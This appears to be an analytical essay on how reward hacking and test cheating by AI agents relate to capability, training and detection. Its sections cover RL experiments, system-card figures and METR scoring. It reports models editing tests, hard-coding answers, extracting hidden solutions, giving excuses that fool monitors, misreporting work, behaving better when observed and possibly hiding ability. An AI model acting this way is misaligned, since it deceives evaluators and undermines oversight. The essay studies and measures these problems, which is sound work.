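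RL may have taught R1-Zero to use exploits. Alternatively, the base model may already have been prone to them, and V3's fine-tuning suppressed the tendency. Testing DeepSeek-R1, which is not among Thaman's 13 models, would help decide between these explanations. R1 shares their base model and had extensive RL on reasoning, but DeepSeek also fine-tuned it on examples and trained it on human preferences. If R1 rarely used exploits, heavy RL alone would not be enough to cause a high rate.

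RL also made R1-Zero more capable. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while V3 scores 39.2% with a tighter limit on answer length. R1-Zero also learned to reason for longer and to explore alternative approaches, which could help it find exploits. The two models succeed about equally often on Thaman's tasks, but they may not be equally good at finding exploits in them.

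R1-Zero's training tasks do not look especially loose, either. DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules because it had found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL. A maths problem with a single numerical answer offers little to exploit. The tests for programming problems may have had loopholes, or training that rewards only final results may be enough to make a model prone to exploits. Thaman cannot distinguish between these explanations with his data, and he treats the comparison as an association between RL-dominated training and exploits, not as a clean test of RL.

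He also points to pairs of models from other developers. In each pair below, he considers the second model more dominated by RL for reasoning.

| Developer | Pair | Change in exploit rate | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3 | +10.9 points | +8.4 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 points | +7.1 points |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1-Zero | +13.3 points | +3.4 points |
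| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.9 points | −2.2 points |

The exploit rate rises in all four pairs, but the success rate also rises in three of them, so greater capability could explain those three as well as RL could. Only Anthropic's pair, where the success rate does not rise, helps distinguish between the two explanations. How to interpret it depends on Thaman's judgement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet leans more towards reasoning than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders do not know how much RL Anthropic gave either model. If Sonnet 4.5 had more, the pair would count against Thaman's explanation and suggest that what the RL rewarded matters more than the amount of RL.

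### Training one model in different ways

Experimenters can avoid these problems by taking one open model and changing its training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can also pass by changing the target or making the test always return True. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the test but fails the original problem, and a program can check this exactly.

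Khalifa and colleagues first applied RL to eight ordinary models, rewarding them for passing the test. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to hack on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying RL. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had used when it could not find an answer.

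The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero, but RL then raised the rate for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 96%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the RL with the same base model, loophole and reward, the rate stayed near zero. About 190 examples therefore changed the rate by more than any gap between models in Thaman's table.

The RL algorithm helps to explain how so few examples could matter. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, the algorithm behind both DeepSeek models, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them. An attempt with reward r_i gets the score

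A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose that a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, one of which hacks the test and earns 1 while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The hack's score is about 3.9. If eight other attempts had solved the problem honestly, the hack's score would be only about 0.9. RL thus reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve, but it can only reinforce hacks that the model tries. A few examples in the fine-tuning data may be enough to make it try one.

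The same training did not affect every model equally. Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked after it, and two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, had hack rates below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues then ran another experiment in which hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Llama3.2-3B's hack rate reached about 80% in all three conditions, even though the 5% set contained only about 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 that had little effect on it before. Khalifa and colleagues infer that such small models learn to hack only when hacks make up a larger share of their training examples.

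Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of its examples were hacks. If this is the same version that reached about 60% with RL alone, the honest examples seem to have limited its hacking. That would fit the idea that fine-tuning suppressed V3's use of exploits.

Developers can also discourage hacks during RL. Khalifa and colleagues deducted a penalty p from the reward for a detected hack, so that it earned 1 − p instead of 1. Hacking fell below 20%, and the model kept improving at the game. But if 15 attempts fail and the remaining one is a hack that earns 0.5, the formula for A_i still gives the hack a score of about 3.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. If eight of those 15 attempts are honest solutions instead, the hack scores slightly below zero. Such a penalty may therefore teach a model to prefer honest solutions where it can find them, while still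 rewarding hacks on problems it can't solve honestly.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which were hacks. A model trained with RL that rewarded only passing the test quickly learned the exploit. A model trained with an additional reward learned from the demonstrations hacked very little and solved almost as many problems as one trained on the true reward.

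Even the details of the training algorithm can affect how often a model hacks its reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a penalty when training changes how the model predicts the text of the prompt, without changing the reward or the environment. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, while standard training led to rates of up to 100%. So two equally capable models trained in the same loose environment could have very different exploit rates.

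These experiments use small models and short tasks, and most of the exploits are obvious edits to a test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* extends the idea beyond programming. Its medical conversation environment, which partly rewards flattery, also induced reward hacking in a small model, Qwen3-4B. Together, the experiments show that training can produce differences as large as those observed between commercial models, but they don't measure how much of the observed difference comes from training.

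### Looseness in training and looseness at test

A loose training environment matters more if the habit models learn there carries over to other environments. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, showing them up to three test cases per problem and hiding the rest. They used a language model to label whether each solution that passed the visible tests did so by hard-coding answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels across this and a second benchmark.

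| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hacks in the arithmetic game | Hacks among passing HumanEval solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 3% |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks, then RL | 96% | 38% |
| The same, with the strongest penalty during RL | under 20% | 15% |

This model had learned to overwrite the test in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval it hard-coded the visible answers, so it carried over a general tendency to exploit the grader rather than a particular trick. Worse programming cannot plausibly explain the rise, even though the figures count only passing solutions and the share of hacks would therefore grow if the model solved fewer problems honestly. If 100 passes included 3 hacks and 97 honest solutions, the number of honest solutions would have to fall to about five before the 3 hacks made up 38% of the total.

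HumanEval is still a loose environment, since a model that sees the tests can hard-code the expected outputs. The experiment shows that the habit can carry over to a different exploit, but it doesn't show what the model would do with no exploit available. METR's programming-contest task is closer to that case, because agents there wrote code to read answers that did not exist.

Larger studies support the same conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues discuss an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as does Thaman. In that experiment, Claude models learned to reward hack during RL in production coding environments, then behaved badly in unrelated settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that were mostly deliberate hacks of harmless tasks.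 The models then hacked in new settings and, in some cases, behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. Hacks made up a much larger share of that training data than the 1.2% in Khalifa and colleagues' data, so the study is weaker evidence about what happens when models are trained on hacks by accident.

A model can therefore learn to use exploits in a loose training environment and then find exploits to use in a loose test environment. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, two equally capable models each find the exploit in 60% of the runs where it is open. When they find it, the model trained in a loose environment uses it half of the time, and the model trained in a tight one uses it 5% of the time. The hardened test environment leaves the exploit open in one task in ten.

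| Training environment | Hardened test environment | Loose test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.3% | 3% |
| Loose | 3% | 30% |

An evaluator who ran both models in the loose test environment would find a gap of 27 percentage points and might attribute it to capability, because both took the same test. The whole gap would come from a training environment that the evaluator never saw. Hardening the test environment would reduce both models' rates of circumvention tenfold, but the loosely trained model would still be ten times as likely as the other to circumvent its constraints, and it would still have that tendency in the next loose environment.

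Training can also determine which fixes to an environment work. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always overwrote the test, while the 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack from RL alone always changed the target. Making the test file read-only would block the larger model's usual hack but not the smaller model's. So an environment that looks secure with one developer's models may be loose with another's.

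A stronger model may discover more exploits during training, so part of the difference that training makes between models may be an indirect effect of capability. Tight training environments should weaken this effect because they leave fewer exploits to find.

### Successive models from one developer

If training can suppress circumvention, a developer that works on the problem might lower the rate while its models improve. Developers publish some of the relevant figures in system cards, the reports on a new model's abilities and safety. For example, Anthropic (2026) investigated reward hacking in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows reward hacking rates on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, as summarised by All Things How and *Reward Hacking*.

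| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

The models are listed in order of capability. Both summaries give the same figures for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic probably kept the test the same across these three models. The hacking rate barely changed with the standard prompt. The newer models improved most clearly when the prompt told them not to hack, although the most capable of the three was not the best in that case. Anthropic may have taught its models to obey an instruction not to hack without making them much less willing to hack when nobody mentions it.

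The samples may be small. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 runs per condition. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three runs. The fall from 37.5% to 12.5% with the prompt against hacking would be from 15 runs to five, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifty.

Mythos Preview looks better on impossible computer-use tasks, in which the agent works through a graphical interface. It hacked in 13.3% of cases with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a prompt against hacking, compared with 24.0% and 31.6% for Opus 4.6. Oddly, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the prompt against hacking. This could be noise, or the prompt may have drawn attention to the possibility of hacking.

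Anthropic's models continued to improve after that. The blogger thezvi ranks Opus 4.8 below Mythos in capability (*Claude Opus 4.8*) and describes Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 (*Claude Opus 5*). The only cheating rates for the 5.5 generation come from outside researchers. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible tasks and on none of Ozer and Nti's.

The apparent sharp fall from Anthropic's series to 2.8% may not reflect a change in the models, because the tasks, the prompts and the agents' chances to report a problem all differ. On Ghosh's tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated nearly eight times as often as Opus 5.5, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 cheated slightly less than Opus. Models from the same developer and generation can therefore differ more than successive generations appear to, and the cheating rates of these three don't follow the order of their release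 dates or capability.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 took more seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work, and describes this as part of a greater tendency to go beyond the user's intent. The comparison is better controlled than most because OpenAI had both models continue the same partly completed sessions, with simulated results for their tool calls. A monitor then rated how serious any misaligned behaviour was. Serious actions were ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems. According to OpenAI, part of the underlying problem is that the model treats an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

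The simulation was good but not perfect. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The behaviour also includes careless deletions that gain the agent nothing, so it covers more than circumvention.

The direction of change also depends on the setting. In a similar simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In AISI's cyber tasks, the two models attempted to cheat about equally often. A developer can therefore improve one kind of honesty while a related problem gets worse, and the rate on one test is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

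Changes in the tests make it hard to compare results across many model releases. OpenAI warns that its severity levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier system cards. In its test of whether models overwrite a user's data, OpenAI previously gave models extra cautionary prompts, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without them. A difference between the published scores would therefore reflect changes in both the model and the prompt.

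Models can also respond differently to the same test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned slightly more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded, and that this reasoning was especially common on impossible coding tasks. If a later model cheats less on those tasks, it might be less willing to cheat or better at recognising the test.

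## How do detection and scoring choices distort the answer?

Plotting circumvention against capability requires accurate measures of both, but circumvention can distort the measure of capability. In June 2026, METR could not establish how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was because the answer depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

### One model, three time horizons

METR expresses capability as a 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is the length of task on which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve of the form

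P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the expert's time on a task and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because the formula gives 50% when t = h.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its performance by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task disallows. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, but it also calculated this model's time horizon in two other ways.

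| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which is evidence against the highest figure.

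GPT-5.4 apparently had a similar but smaller split. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives a time horizon of 5.7 hours if hacks count as failures and about 13 if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 12 hours, so the scoring rule could decide which model looks more capable. But the article is labelled as AI-generated, takes its figures from an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026.

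A modest amount of cheating can change the horizon a lot. Suppose that on eight-hour tasks a model passes 45% of its runs honestly and 15% by cheating, and fails the other 40%. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With β = 0.5, the corresponding horizons are 5.4, 10.1 and 18 hours.

There are few long tasks, so rescoring a few runs can change the results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which frontier models were improving in 2025. METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed faulty tasks, including some that were easy to reward hack. These changes should make the capability figures more accurate, but they also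 mean that a lower cheating rate on the new suite could come from the tasks and not the models.

### How each scoring rule tilts the plot

Suppose a model can pass 60% of tasks honestly, cheats in 30% of its runs, and always passes when it cheats. Its measured pass rate depends on the scoring rule and on which tasks it cheats on. An equally capable model that never cheats would score 60% in every case in the next table.

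| Tasks on which the model cheats | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks it could not do honestly | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| Both kinds, at the same rate | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| Only tasks it could do honestly | 30% | 43% | 60% |

Counting a cheating run as a failure makes the model's capability score either correct or too low, which biases a plot of many models towards showing that more capable models cheat less. Counting the run as a success has the opposite effect. Discarding cheating runs can bias the plot in either direction, and gives the right score only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not do without cheating.

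Evaluators rarely know which row applies. In Kouremetis and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 solved far more puzzles honestly when the prompt told it not to cheat, so without that instruction it must often have cheated on puzzles it could solve. If GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on METR's tasks, 11.3 hours is an underestimate.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR detected a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model on its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The model would be at the top of a plot of cheating against capability, but its measured capability, and perhaps the direction of the trend, would depend on the scoring rule.

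The vertical position is uncertain too. METR believes that harness prompts and exact task wording can influence cheating rates. In AISI's cyber tasks, GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the two evaluations do not clearly disagree.

### Missed cases

If e is the true exploit rate, the rate that an evaluator records is

r = s × e + f × (1 − e)

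where s is the share of circumventing runs that the detector catches and f is the share of innocent runs that it flags by mistake. Suppose that the true rate rises from 10% to 18% as models improve, but their exploits grow subtler and detection falls from 90% to 50%. With no false alarms, the evaluator records 0.9 × 10% = 9% at first and 0.5 × 18% = 9% later. The recorded rate doesn't change, although undetected circumvention has risen from 1% of runs to 9%.

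Monitors can miss much more cheating when tasks are more complex. Zhong and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, look for cheating in runs that had passed ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench codebases, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. If a monitor flagged 20% of runs in each setting, with no false alarms, the true cheating rate would be about 23% on the contest problems and between 31% and 48% on SWE-bench.

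Some agents gave plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. In one SWE-bench task, an agent had to replace outdated option names in the web framework Django, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The monitor, Claude Opus 4, judged this legitimate. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

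A detector can also miss more cheating by one developer's models than by another's. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, test edits made up more than 79% of the successful cheating by Claude models. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs. Assuming one method per run, test edits can account for at most 58% of their cheating. A detector that checked only for edited test files would therefore report less cheating by the OpenAI models than by Claude models, even if their true rates were the same.

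A monitor that relies on written reasoning has a similar weakness. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because the model determines when to reason at length. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half of the time.

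To check a detector by hand, researchers need to read more runs than they usually do. Thaman found no missed exploits in a random sample of 50 unflagged runs from the Reward Hacking Benchmark. But if 5.8% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still include none about one time in twenty. The detector flagged 4.6% of runs on average, so at that 5.8% rate it would have missed over half of the exploits, and the audit can't rule this out. Researchers would have to read about 300 unflagged runs and find no exploits to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% contain one.

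The audit provides even less evidence about the models with the lowest exploit rates. If Thaman's sample was spread evenly over the 13 models, only about eight of the 50 unflagged runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models with no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. Thaman describes the published rates as lower bounds and warns that the detection rules may miss new strategies.

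### Comparing detectors

Gabor and colleagues compared several detection methods on EvilGenie's programming problems. They used language models to judge 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, and had people review the suspicious cases. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cases that the reviewers confirmed and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, where the right label was debatable. On the well-posed problems, GPT-5 missed no cases, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four.

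Hidden tests were less reliable. Claude Code wrote three solutions that passed every hidden test by exploiting a pattern in the test data, without solving the general problem. The judges made hidden tests largely redundant, so Gabor and colleagues stopped using the tests when they compared more models. But contest problems are short, and the judges may do worse on research code.

Apart from a spot check, the reviewers behind these error rates examined only solutions that a detector had flagged. A hack that fooled every detector would therefore count as an honest solution rather than a miss.

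Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5, a rate of 2.3%. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of runs without hacks. At those rates, it would catch 15 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms across the 789 runs. Counting every flagged run as a hack would give an exploit rate of 6.4%, nearly three times the true figure.

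METR has several people check the flagged runs before it changes any scores. This can remove false alarms, but it can't recover missed hacks unless the reviewers also read unflagged runs. Better monitors can also make newer models appear to cheat more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that its team had improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Comparing models from before and after such a change requires using the same monitor on both sets of runs.

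Evaluators also choose which comparisons to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies, so the absence of a reported difference is not evidence that their models behave alike.

### Innocent runs counted as circumvention

In all three false alarms that Thaman found, the agent had listed a directory containing the grader's metadata but had not used the metadata. These false alarms make up 6% of flagged runs. Thaman calls this the false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of innocent runs that are flagged, which is about 0.3% here. Such errors could still create a false link between capability and circumvention if more capable agents explore their surroundings more thoroughly.

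An unexpected action isn't always an attempt to raise the score. In six of EvilGenie's tasks, Gemini CLI deleted the test script after writing a correct solution, probably because it learned in training to clean up its own test files. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. They treat heuristic solutions similarly, such as a program that solves small inputs correctly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. The next table shows how much these classifications affect the rates on the 145 well-posed problems.

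| What counts | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers and altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Also heuristic solutions | 1.4% | 22.8% | 0.7% |
| Also deleted test files | 1.4% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

Claude Code's rate is three times Codex's under the strict definition and about 16 times Codex's if heuristics count. The small rates are imprecise, since 0.7% is a single solution, but Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions reflect a real difference. Whether those solutions are circumvention depends on whether the user would accept an incomplete program as a best effort.

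Agents may also misunderstand what the rules permit. When AISI asked models about actions it had classified as cheating, the models often said the actions were allowed. AISI says this could reflect genuine misunderstanding. Such runs still count as circumvention if the rules clearly prohibit the action, but they are weak evidence that the model would break a rule it understood.

Agents sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks, so a flag on one isn't necessarily a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues also ran their monitors on solvable tasks and read some of the flagged runs, most of which were real cheating. The flag rate on solvable tasks is therefore only an upper limit on how often the monitors raised false alarms. Planted exploits like those in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoid many of these judgements about whether a run was cheating.

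### Models that suspect a test

Even a perfect detector can give a misleading rate if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose two models both cheat in 20% of runs when they suspect nothing and in 4% when they suspect a test. If the weaker model suspects a test in half of its runs and the stronger one in 90%, their recorded rates are 12% and 5.6%. The stronger model looks better behaved, even though both would cheat equally often outside the test.

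Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less on impossible tasks when told that the session was recorded, which suggests that a model may cheat less when it believes it is being observed. A model could also cheat more in a test that resembles training environments in which cheating earned a reward.

The number of times a model mentions being tested is a poor basis for correcting its exploit rate, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautions in its system card that the model may still have recognised the tests. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also found slightly more reasoning about grading in GPT-5.6 Sol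 than in GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to detect, but the next model's may not be. METR takes some reassurance from OpenAI having detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. But it says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that telling this apart from a real improvement requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in ordinary pre-release testing.

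The capability measure can also be distorted when a model suspects it is being tested. METR warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations. A strong model that hid some of its ability and also refrained from cheating would look like a weak, honest one.
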